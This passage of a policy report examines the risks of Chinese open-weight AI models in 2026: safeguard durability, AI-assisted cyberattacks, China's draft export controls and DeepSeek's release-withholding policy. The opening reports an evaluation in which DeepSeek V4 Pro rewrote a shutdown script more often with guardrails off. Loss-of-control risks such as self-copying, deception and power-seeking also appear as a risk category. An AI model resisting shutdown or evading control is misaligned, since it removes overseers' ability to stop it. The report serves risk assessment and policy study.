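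Rewriting a script is also far from escaping human control. A person who controls the computer can still stop the program by other means, and Concordia AI found that V4 Pro had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long. Concordia AI and Z.AI left loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, citing a lack of substantial evidence. The difference between 40% and 12% is a small piece of such evidence, since people who run their own copies can leave the guardrails out.

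### Whether safeguards can last in open weights

Anyone with a model's weights can run it without outside protection, so researchers have looked for safeguards that stay effective after release. The most promising approach so far is filtering the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge through further training. The filtered models had a tenfold advantage over models with safeguards added later, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

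Filtering protects best against people who do not know what to look for, because users can still supply the missing information. The experiment also used small models by current standards. GLM-5.2 has more than a hundred times as many weights, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science left in its training data.

It is less clear that the same approach would work for hacking. Most users never need specialised text about biological threats, but much of the knowledge needed to exploit a program is also needed to write or repair one. Moonshot has since tried removing hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

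*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The researchers assumed that a capable attacker would retrain the model, so they retrained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These copies still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below its "high" risk level in both areas. They might have slightly increased the biology capabilities already available from open models. OpenAI took the results into account when it decided to publish the weights.

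This is the right kind of test for an open release because it measures the model an attacker could make as well as the one the developer publishes. An obvious weakness is that OpenAI was judging its own product. The result also depends on 2025 methods, and people will be able to apply better ones to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

The later evaluations of Chinese models did not test copies retrained to remove refusals. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusals intact and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model only through an API. The institutes did measure K3's hacking ability directly, and its refusals did not get in the way, so removing them might not have changed those results much. In biology, where refusals are more common, a retrained copy could be considerably more useful to an attacker than the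 published tests suggest.

None of the 2026 evaluations found a released model whose safeguards would hold against a determined attacker. AISI still thinks that combining several approaches could meaningfully reduce the risk, although none of them guarantees safety.

### Attacks in the field

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers were using software that lets a language model plan and carry out the steps of a break-in. Security professionals had developed this kind of software for authorised testing. The NCSC attributed the attackers' greater speed, persistence and low costs to combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models.

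So these attackers have two sources, open models and hosted access bought from resellers. Neither *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) nor *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) gives a figure for how many attacks used each. Without open models, some of these attackers would presumably buy from the resellers instead, at a higher price and with some risk that the developer would notice.

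At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A criminal who wants to attack thousands of targets may well prefer a cheaper, weaker model if it is good enough.

Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that the company, which sells protection against cyberattacks, was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. In one case, attackers picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI model to find a way in, with hardly any guidance. Within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a common type of flaw in how the organisation's systems handled database requests. Loui said of the models in use, "These are older models, the safeguards are easy to overcome." Johnson gives DeepSeek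 as an example of an accessible model that skilled attackers can turn into a powerful tool, but does not identify the model used in the Argentine case.

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were also "noisy", or easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. It judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, but many organisations do not install updates promptly. In October, attackers reportedly breached the European Commission with Artex, the most prominent of these tools.

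Three weeks earlier, at the launch of its annual review on 3 November, the NCSC had given a less alarming account. Officials described a surge in the number of software flaws people were finding, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements can be true, because attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand. In that case, AI-assisted attacks would rise faster than the total.

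### How open weights help defenders

Anyone can use the same models for protection. A company can run an open model on its own machines to search its private code for flaws. It can also rely on the model staying the same, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. AISI counts privacy and stability among the benefits of open weights, and some of its staff do safety research that requires open weights.

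Foreign governments and independent researchers in China would know much less about Chinese models if the developers kept them closed. CAISI could download GLM-5.2, run it on government servers and reproduce some of Z.AI's published results without the company's cooperation. The institutes had to evaluate Kimi K3 on the available hosting and leave out some of their usual tests because its weights were not yet public.

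It is harder to show that open models help defenders as much as they help attackers. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month. But he was speaking about AI in general, and closed models are better at this work. Attackers also have more to gain than defenders from a model that nobody is monitoring, because defenders with nothing to hide can usually buy access to a closed one.

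Defenders also have to be more careful with AI, because their agents could take down the systems they are meant to protect, while an attacker loses little if an agent crashes somebody else's server. In September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

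Open models lag behind closed ones, so defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before open models become good enough to exploit them. On AISI's figures, the lag is four to seven months. On 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, which had no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If that lag holds, an open model could do the same between April and July 2027.

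### Evidence about catastrophe

Controlled tests and reports from the field now agree, giving fairly good evidence that released models make ordinary cybercrime cheaper and easier. Evidence that any of them could cause a catastrophe is much weaker. Kimi K3, which came closest in these tests, completed one in ten simulated attacks on an undefended network and never gained full ability to run its own code in the browser test. Attackers can do serious damage with less capability than that, especially to hospitals and small companies, but the damage so far resembles what human hackers were already causing.

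Published biology tests mostly measure knowledge. A model that outscores people on questions about laboratory work may help a novice with one step but not the next, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Concordia AI says only that V4 Pro "may reduce knowledge barriers" for certain tasks. That is a reason for concern about later models, but it does not show that V4 Pro could help anyone cause mass deaths.

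Thin evidence of danger is not strong evidence of safety either, particularly when so few testers have tried the worst case.

No tester has yet reported a Chinese open model that can reliably break into well-defended networks or guide a novice through making a pathogen. So Chinese officials could reasonably have allowed all of these releases while still intending to stop a much more dangerous one.

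## Export controls and legal power over weight releases

Chinese officials would need legal authority to stop a much more dangerous release. Before October 2026 they had no rule written for model weights, so they would have had to use laws meant for other purposes or speak privately to the company. That month the commerce and science ministries proposed requiring export licences for the most advanced AI models, and ordered companies to register such exports in the meantime. They also promised to license open-source releases almost automatically.

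### The law before October 2026

China's main rule on generative AI, the *Interim Measures* of 2023, applies to anyone who offers services that generate text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A developer that uploaded weights to Hugging Face and ran no service in China therefore had no duty under the measures to test the model, tell a regulator or wait for permission.

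Most of the leading developers run a chatbot in China, which requires a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration. Companies had filed 868 generative AI services by 30 April 2026, according to the industry newsletter *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Another 530 apps and features had completed a lighter registration for products that only call a model someone has already filed.

A regulator who disliked a model could delay the filing of its chatbot, and the developer would lose its Chinese users. That threat might be enough to stop a release. But the measures give the regulator no power over the weights, and a developer can publish them before it files the service. The drafters were mainly concerned with illegal content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and much less with hacking or weapons.

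Export law was a more promising tool. Liu Xiayi and colleagues (2026), in *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describe two systems that overlapped in April 2026. One is the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export (the export catalogue), based on the Foreign Trade Law. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The other, under the Export Control Law, covers goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. Liu and colleagues also report that since 2025 regulators have been examining transfers of core AI technology more closely, including when its ownership does not change.

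The July 2025 edition of the catalogue, in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the protection of human health or safety among the grounds for restricting an export. That ground could apply to a model capable of helping someone make a pathogen. But the catalogue restricts technologies by naming them, and the ministries did not publish a proposal to add large models until October 2026.

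### Talks with companies in June and July 2026

Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.AI and other companies. The talks covered the companies' unreleased models, according to a later Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

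Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, a short summary of the reporting, says the closed-door talks began in June. The commerce ministry led them, and the state planning agency took part. They covered both open and closed models, with options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Officials had not decided anything. The public evidence consisted of reports about meetings and one unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars.

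On 17 July, Xi publicly urged the world to encourage open source while his officials were evidently still free to discuss keeping the best open models at home. This suggests that endorsement of open source had not already settled the question, though it is evidence only that limits were discussed. Those limits concerned overseas access. Since people in China could also misuse the models, this suggests that officials wanted to protect a national asset at least as much as to prevent misuse.

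In October, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a semi-official article on the drafting, *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (roughly, "What is this 'Chinese AI ban' about?"). It reported that work on the new rules began in the first half of the year. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who had taken part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the details of some AI items kept changing over several months and that the published text reflected many of the companies' concerns.

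In 2023, companies and scholars got the generative AI rules softened after the first draft came out. This time, much of the bargaining seems to have happened before outsiders saw any text, so it is impossible to tell whether officials always meant to allow open-source releases or companies won that concession. The strictest option from the summer, keeping the best models in China, does not appear in what has been published on open releases. Officials may have rejected or only postponed it.

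### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). It imposed a duty to register exports, which took effect the same day. It also contains a proposal that has no legal force until the ministries adopt it.

The proposal would add 40 technologies to the export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI items cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries planned to prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. They invited comments until 15 November on the choice of technologies, the numerical thresholds and the exemptions.

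The duty to register fills the gap until a revised catalogue comes into force. Before exporting any technology on the draft list, a company must enter the details in the commerce ministry's online system. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October are included. A company must register when it:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
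- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
- does anything else for which the ministry has specifically required registration.

An open-weight release fits the second case, because a licence such as MIT gives people everywhere permission to use the model. The ministries want to know who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what expected price, but a developer that posts a file for anyone to download cannot name the recipients and usually charges nothing. The announcement does not list safety test results among the main information to be registered.

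In its answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry added that companies must judge for themselves whether they have to register. It also explained that the proposed rules would treat each main way of taking a model abroad according to whether restricted technology moves out of China.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
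|---|---|
| Offers it to foreigners through an API, a website, an app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Leaves up weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs it locally abroad in other, riskier settings | Ordinary licence |

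An automatic licence is an export permission that officials grant as a matter of course once the exporter files for it. The ministry's phrase is *ji bao ji chu*, roughly "export as soon as you report", which it qualified with "basically". It offered this treatment to support open-source AI. Companies that take part in joint research abroad or in setting international standards would get it too.

New open releases are not exempt from the controls, though some summaries of the announcement could give that impression. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) correctly reports that models that are already open fall outside the controls, while future ones can get an automatic licence. Public technology is exempt because export controls can do nothing about a file that people have already copied.

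The exclusion of hosted access from export controls may affect later limits on weight releases more than anything written about open source. If Beijing refused to let a company publish a model's weights, the company could still sell access to the same model in Europe or Brazil, losing some customers but keeping a business abroad. A ban would be much more expensive for the industry if it also ended foreign sales.

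### Three tests for a restricted model

The draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), a website's item-by-item reading of the annex:

- training took at least 10^26 operations, the individual sums a computer performs;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for practical purposes means weights;
- its capability is "globally leading", meaning in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

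Its code in the draft is 266504X, where 26 is the year, 65 the industry and 04 the serial number. The X means the technology is restricted, while prohibited technologies have a J instead.

A common rule of thumb for the first test is

training operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens.

Active weights are those the model uses for each token. The 6 comes from two operations per weight to process a token and about four more to work out how the weight should change. DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, has 37 billion active weights and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took

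6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about one thirtieth of the threshold. The rule of thumb leaves out later stages, such as R1's training on mathematics and coding problems, but those stages would have had to use 29 times as much computing as V3 itself to reach the threshold.

Newer models are much larger, but even they would have to train on an enormous amount of text to reach 10^26 operations. The table shows how many tokens each would need, calculated by rearranging the formula.

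| Model | All weights | Active weights | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 operations | At least 2 trillion weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 450 trillion | No |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 521 trillion | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 175 trillion | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 160 trillion | Yes |

If Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro on 40 trillion tokens, almost three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, the training would have taken about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the threshold. Moonshot could have used more computing in later stages, so this doesn't prove that the model falls below the threshold. But the first test probably covers few of the leading Chinese models, because they use only a small share of their weights at a time, which keeps the operation count low.

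The size test covers more models, assuming it counts total parameters and not just active ones. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the threshold. In July, People's Daily Online celebrated it as the world's largest open model in *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). Less than three months later, the ministries proposed restricting new models of that size. The proposal would not affect K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, because their weights were already public. Qwen4-Max also exceeds the threshold, but Alibaba has offered it only as a hosted service, which the draft does not restrict.

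Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, nearly three weeks after the duty to register began. If the size test counts all weights, Moonshot had to register before releasing them. Any licence requirement was still a proposal.

DeepSeek's V4 is too small to meet the size test, but it could still qualify through its rank. Its largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to China AI News Digest, a newsletter that translates Chinese headlines.

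Size is a crude guide to danger. A company could avoid the size test by training a model with 1.9 trillion weights and lose very little, and better training methods will probably fit more ability into smaller models every year. The top-ten test doesn't become outdated in this way, because the standard rises as models improve. But it is the hardest to apply, because rankings differ and the best-known ones change from week to week. If American companies each have several closed models near the top, a Chinese model could be the best open model and still rank eleventh.

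The top-ten test may still work fairly well for catastrophic capabilities. The first model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or reliably break into well-defended networks, would very likely be among the ten best. The test would also catch many harmless models, but that matters little while licences for open releases are granted automatically.

### What the draft would ban

The ministries want to prohibit the export of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Core data is the most tightly protected class in China's data law and covers information important to national security and the economy. A model trained on the next class down, "important data", would need a licence. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that the number of parameters doesn't matter here.

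The annex also restricts advanced agents, which Token Runner describes as able to break a task into at least 20 steps, run at least 60 agents at once and use at least 200 tools. It prohibits advanced agents built specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, as 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) also reports. These rules protect state secrets and state systems, and would hardly affect the release of an ordinary chatbot model.

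Another prohibited item, AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and altering it to help it escape detection, is much more closely related to the danger of open weights. The use of AI to help find vulnerabilities would be restricted, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订〈中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录〉* (2026). The commerce ministry argued that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, endangering "the common security of humanity" as well as China. It also mentioned *shikong* (loss of control) and keeping AI under human control.

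This reasoning concerns misuse by whoever obtains the technology, so it applies directly to model weights that anyone can download. Reuters linked Beijing's worry to Anthropic's Mythos, but added that Chinese companies had responded by trying to build their own versions (via AsiaOne). The ministry's explanation of the AI items does not mention biological weapons. The draft would ban the export of certain technology involving dangerous microbes, but it treats this technology as a branch of biomedicine, not as a capability of AI models.

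It's unclear whether the ban on malicious code covers general models. Kimi K3 will try to write exploits if asked, as will many other general models. If a general model counts as "technology for generating malicious code" once it writes exploits well enough, the ministries could forbid its release under the draft as written. If the item covers only tools built for the purpose, an equally dangerous general model could still qualify for an automatic licence. Liu Hongmei, one of the lawyers, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply for permission to export restricted technologies but may not export prohibited ones at all. The promise of automatic licences therefore presumably doesn't cover prohibited technologies, though the ministry did not say so explicitly.

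Companies benefit from the narrow reading. According to Yuyuan Tantian, by then they were more concerned with getting clearer guidance on how to apply the rules.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

Late on 22 October (23:49 on 华尔街见闻's copy), Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. The next day, MiniMax confirmed in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of "certain" models, some recently released and some still to come, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026).

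A company that registers tells the ministry what it is about to export, and nothing in the announcement requires the ministry's approval. Token Runner describes registration as "not a licence". AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), another Reuters story, therefore overstates it by calling it state approval. Officials could presumably have asked DeepSeek or MiniMax to wait, but nobody has reported such a request.

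Both companies had finished registering within six days of the announcement. In that time the ministry could have read the forms and perhaps asked questions, but it is very unlikely that anyone ran thorough safety tests on each model, especially since MiniMax's registration included unreleased models.

DeepSeek's registration is a little puzzling because V4 is below the size threshold. The company may have thought V4 ranked in the world's top ten, or it may have been preparing a larger model. It may also have registered to be safe, since the ministry leaves companies to decide whether they are covered. If cautious companies register models they don't have to, officials will learn about more releases than the thresholds cover.

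Chinese business reporters welcomed the news. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) quotes an unnamed securities analyst who said many foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure whether Chinese models complied with the rules. The founder of a start-up that sells AI to businesses abroad said smaller companies had been guessing where the legal boundary lay and had pursued much of their overseas business cautiously. The founder expected other open-model developers to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax.

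Both gain when foreigners trust Chinese AI, so one would expect them to be optimistic. Still, companies that think a licensing system helps sales are unlikely to campaign against it, which makes it easier for the state to keep and expand it.

The ministries had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue when Token Runner checked their pages on 28 October. The promised automatic licence cannot take effect until they adopt a final catalogue, and companies have to register in the meantime.

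### Formality or control

Arguably, none of this restrains anybody. Companies file a form and publish, and the information they must provide is about trade, not safety. Officials designed the system to be quick and promised to keep it that way. Yuyuan Tantian presented it as good news that the ministry had said more about what it would not control than about what it would. In early November, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, then the strongest open-weight model in the world, without any reported difficulty.

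I think that is right as a description of October and November 2026, but it omits the advance notice that the state now gets and did not get in September. A developer above any of the thresholds must tell a ministry before it publishes weights. In its answers, the ministry said the purposes were to learn what companies want to export, to manage exports more scientifically, and to guard against "potential export risks". Before this requirement, officials might have first heard of a release from the company's launch notice, as everyone else did.

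Tightening the system would also be legally simple, because it would not require a new law. If the ministries adopt the draft, they could later remove open-source releases above some threshold from the list of cases that qualify for automatic licences. Developers would then need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse. The ministries could also lower a threshold or move a type of model from the restricted list to the prohibited one. The Foreign Trade Law already lets the commerce ministry revise the catalogue together with other departments, and it has done so several times since 2001.

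The ministry promised to keep adjusting the list. Its only example was removing technologies that are no longer advanced, so the promise was meant to reassure exporters. However, the ministry can use the same procedure to add technologies.

Yuyuan Tantian was more frank about the long-term aim. It described the management of technology exports as a "state capability" that China should learn to use precisely. It also proposed "targeted interception", which meant finding and stopping particular transfers that threaten national security while ordinary trade continues. The targets it named were the theft of core technology and sensitive transfers disguised as business deals. An openly published model fits neither category, but a government that can pick out one transfer among thousands could use the same staff and database to stop a model's release.

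The post gives a reason to test models before release, though it doesn't draw that conclusion. It notes that training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips, while evaluating one for danger takes far fewer resources, so government departments can do it too. It also argues that open weights help because outside researchers can study them cheaply and build safety tools. That is true, but this testing happens after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

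Yuyuan Tantian also contrasted China's rules with American ones, which it accused of sorting countries into friends and rivals. The contrast is weaker than it claims, because China's rules require companies to report the destination of each export and would give members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, extra help with licences for joint projects. The contrast doesn't matter for open weights. A file on a public website is available to every country at once, so officials can only decide whether to allow the release.

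An export rule also has gaps that a rule on releases would not. The ministry's test is whether technology leaves China. A company that trained a model entirely in a data centre in Malaysia could argue that nothing had left, and the draft makes it easier for Chinese companies to run such centres. The ministry has not explained how much an updated version of a public model must differ before it counts as new. The announcement's main text mentions no penalty for publishing first and registering afterwards. Officials could surely still punish a company that did this, but they could not retrieve the published weights.

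The thresholds would also miss a fairly small model trained only on specialised biology. Such a model would have far fewer than 2 trillion weights, need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train and not appear on any general ranking. Its developer could publish it without notifying the ministry, unless the model was trained on protected data or fell under another item on the list.

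## Company rules for withholding weights

The ministries have promised to license open releases almost automatically, so for now the decision to withhold a dangerous model falls mainly to its developer. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it would make that decision. The company promised to keep releasing open weights but also set out, for the first time, when it would withhold them.

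It is unclear whether the policy is in force. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, and people were reading saved copies. The report gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or had second thoughts. On 8 December, the state-run Global Times still treated the policy as current.

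DeepSeek had previously been more secretive. In September 2025, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) cited a newspaper report that the company had assessed the dangers of its models without publishing the results.

### The risks DeepSeek tests for

The policy covers four kinds of risk, which 观察者网 and 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describe in some detail:

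- **Cyberattacks:** the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** the model could make it easier to design, obtain, spread or use such weapons.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway decision-makers whose choices have major effects.
- **Loss of control:** the model could escape human control, for example by copying itself, deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals.

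In each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted service but much less so for open weights, because people can retrain them.

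DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), so it can offer a model on its website without publishing the weights. Before any open release, it tests the model in all four areas with its server-side guardrails switched off. Concordia AI's shutdown test a week earlier had shown how much difference these guardrails can make.

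None of the reports on the policy mentions tests on a retrained copy of the model, like those OpenAI ran before it published gpt-oss. Without such tests, DeepSeek could seriously underestimate the danger, especially in biology.

### Three levels of release

DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed models available through a controlled interface, then assigns the new model a level from L1 to L3 in each risk area. The conditions below come mainly from 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

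| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek compares the risk with fixed red lines, applies safeguards strictly, completes the test without guardrails, considers releasing in stages, and gets its ethics committee's approval |
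| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The red-line analysis shows a margin of safety, which DeepSeek records internally, and the committee approves |

At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Filtering the training data is the obvious candidate. A staged release could mean offering hosted access first and then giving the weights to a few trusted testers, but the release can no longer be staged once anyone can download them.

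DeepSeek also counts licences among its safeguards. 程 reports that the company intends its licence and acceptable-use terms to cover all the harms in the policy. But the MIT licence, which DeepSeek has usually chosen, sets no limits on use, so the company would have to add separate terms.

If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. It could pause it, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

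The policy would probably not have stopped DeepSeek's recent releases. Concordia AI found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities weaker than those of the best open models in every area it tested, which would make V4 Pro an L1 model in all of them. R1 is less certain because it matched OpenAI's leading reasoning model in general ability in January 2025, so DeepSeek would probably have needed a red-line analysis before publishing it.

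### Red lines from Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

The three levels show only how a model compares with others. To decide whether a model is too dangerous in absolute terms, DeepSeek refers to version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework's red lines mark dangers that a developer should not accept. The first version, published in July 2025, also had lower "yellow lines" as early warnings.

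DeepSeek's analysis covers five kinds of red line across its four risk areas. 观察者网 reports that the analysis defines a risk by three things:

- **Deployment environment:** where the model runs and what it can reach.
- **Threat source:** who or what would cause the harm, such as a criminal group or the model itself.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model would have to be able to do for the harm to happen.

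A model that can plan an attack on a power grid is much less dangerous on a monitored server restricted to vetted engineers than on a criminal's own computer. Once DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, it no longer controls where the model runs or who uses it, so its case for an open release has to depend almost entirely on what the model can't do.

Concordia AI has become unusually influential in this field. It co-wrote these red lines and Z.AI's framework for open-weight models, and DeepSeek paid it to test V4 Pro. Shared standards make companies easier to compare, but if Concordia AI has overlooked a danger, several developers could miss it too.

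### A model with one dangerous skill

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that is average overall but hacks as well as the best closed models. The policy handles this case well, because DeepSeek grades each risk area separately and ignores overall rankings, as 赵 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) both report. The model's grades might be:

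| Risk area | Comparison | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Equal to the leading closed models | L3 |
| Chemical and biological risks | Below the strongest open model | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | Below the strongest open model | L1 |
| Loss of control | Below the strongest open model | L1 |

DeepSeek can't publish the model's three safer abilities and withhold the fourth, because all its abilities are in the same weights. The L3 grade for cyberattacks therefore determines the conditions for the whole release.

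The evaluators would switch off the guardrails, test how well the model can hack, and compare the results with the red line. If it could reliably break into well-defended networks, there would presumably be no margin of safety, and DeepSeek would have to withhold the weights. The company could still seek approval for hosted access, with filters and checks on customers. It could also remove the dangerous ability, for example by training a new version without hacking material, and then repeat the full assessment.

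An L3 grade creates a strong presumption against publishing but does not forbid it. If the model could find flaws only in badly maintained software and needed an expert's help to exploit them, the committee could instead decide that the model was far enough below the red line and approve the release.

Beijing's draft export rules might not cover this model if it had fewer than 2 trillion weights and took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, because its average overall performance would keep it out of the world's top ten.

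The comparison with closed models will be imprecise because DeepSeek can generally use competitors' models only through their public interfaces, where filters block many hacking requests. This may make the closed models look weaker than they are. DeepSeek's own models would then reach L3 too easily, which is safer than reaching it too rarely.

### How the baseline could rise

Each stronger open model that a company publishes raises the standard that separates L1 from L2. A series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could in principle end with a catastrophically dangerous model being classed as ordinary.

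A hypothetical score for hacking ability can illustrate where DeepSeek's rules work and where they might fail. DeepSeek has no such score, but in this example the leading closed model scores 95 and the red line is 90.

| DeepSeek's new model | Strongest open model at the time | Level | Red-line analysis required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 60 | L2 | Yes |
| 64 | 65, after DeepSeek published the model above | L1 | No |
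| 70 | 65 | L2 | Yes |
| 91 | 92, after a rival published its own model | L1 | No |

The model that scores 64 is treated more leniently than it would have been earlier, but it doesn't raise the baseline because a stronger model is already public. DeepSeek can raise the baseline only by publishing a model stronger than every existing open one. Such a model is always at L2 or L3, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. DeepSeek's own small L1 releases therefore can't lead to catastrophe as long as it keeps the red lines where they are and applies them honestly.

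The last row is more worrying. In it, a rival without similar rules publishes a model above the red line, and DeepSeek's model, which is almost as dangerous, drops to L1. DeepSeek's model would still have to pass the usual safety assessment, but the evaluators could argue that it adds little risk because anyone who wants the dangerous ability can already download the rival's model.

That argument is reasonable for a single release but weaker for ten. DeepSeek has one provision that addresses this. 程 reports that the company's risk estimates must record severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and marginal and cumulative contributions. The marginal contribution is what a release adds to existing risk, and the cumulative contribution should show how several small additions build up. But recording the cumulative risk doesn't oblige DeepSeek to act on it, and none of the reports mentions a limit on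 the total.

Comparing models only by ability can also miss the effect of price. DeepSeek V4 Pro was far cheaper to run than GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated attacks. A model that counts as L1 because it is weaker than its best open rival can still make attacks affordable for many more criminals.

The boundary between L2 and L3 also moves as closed models improve, so a model that DeepSeek withholds at L3 may drop to L2 a few months later without any change to its weights. The red-line analysis would still apply, but the reports mention the explicit margin of safety only for L3. The policy may delay some releases rather than prevent them, though even a delay would help defenders.

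### How much outsiders can check

DeepSeek decides for itself which level a model belongs to, how close it is to a red line and whether to publish it. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. That analysis would be the main justification for releasing the weights of an L3 model.

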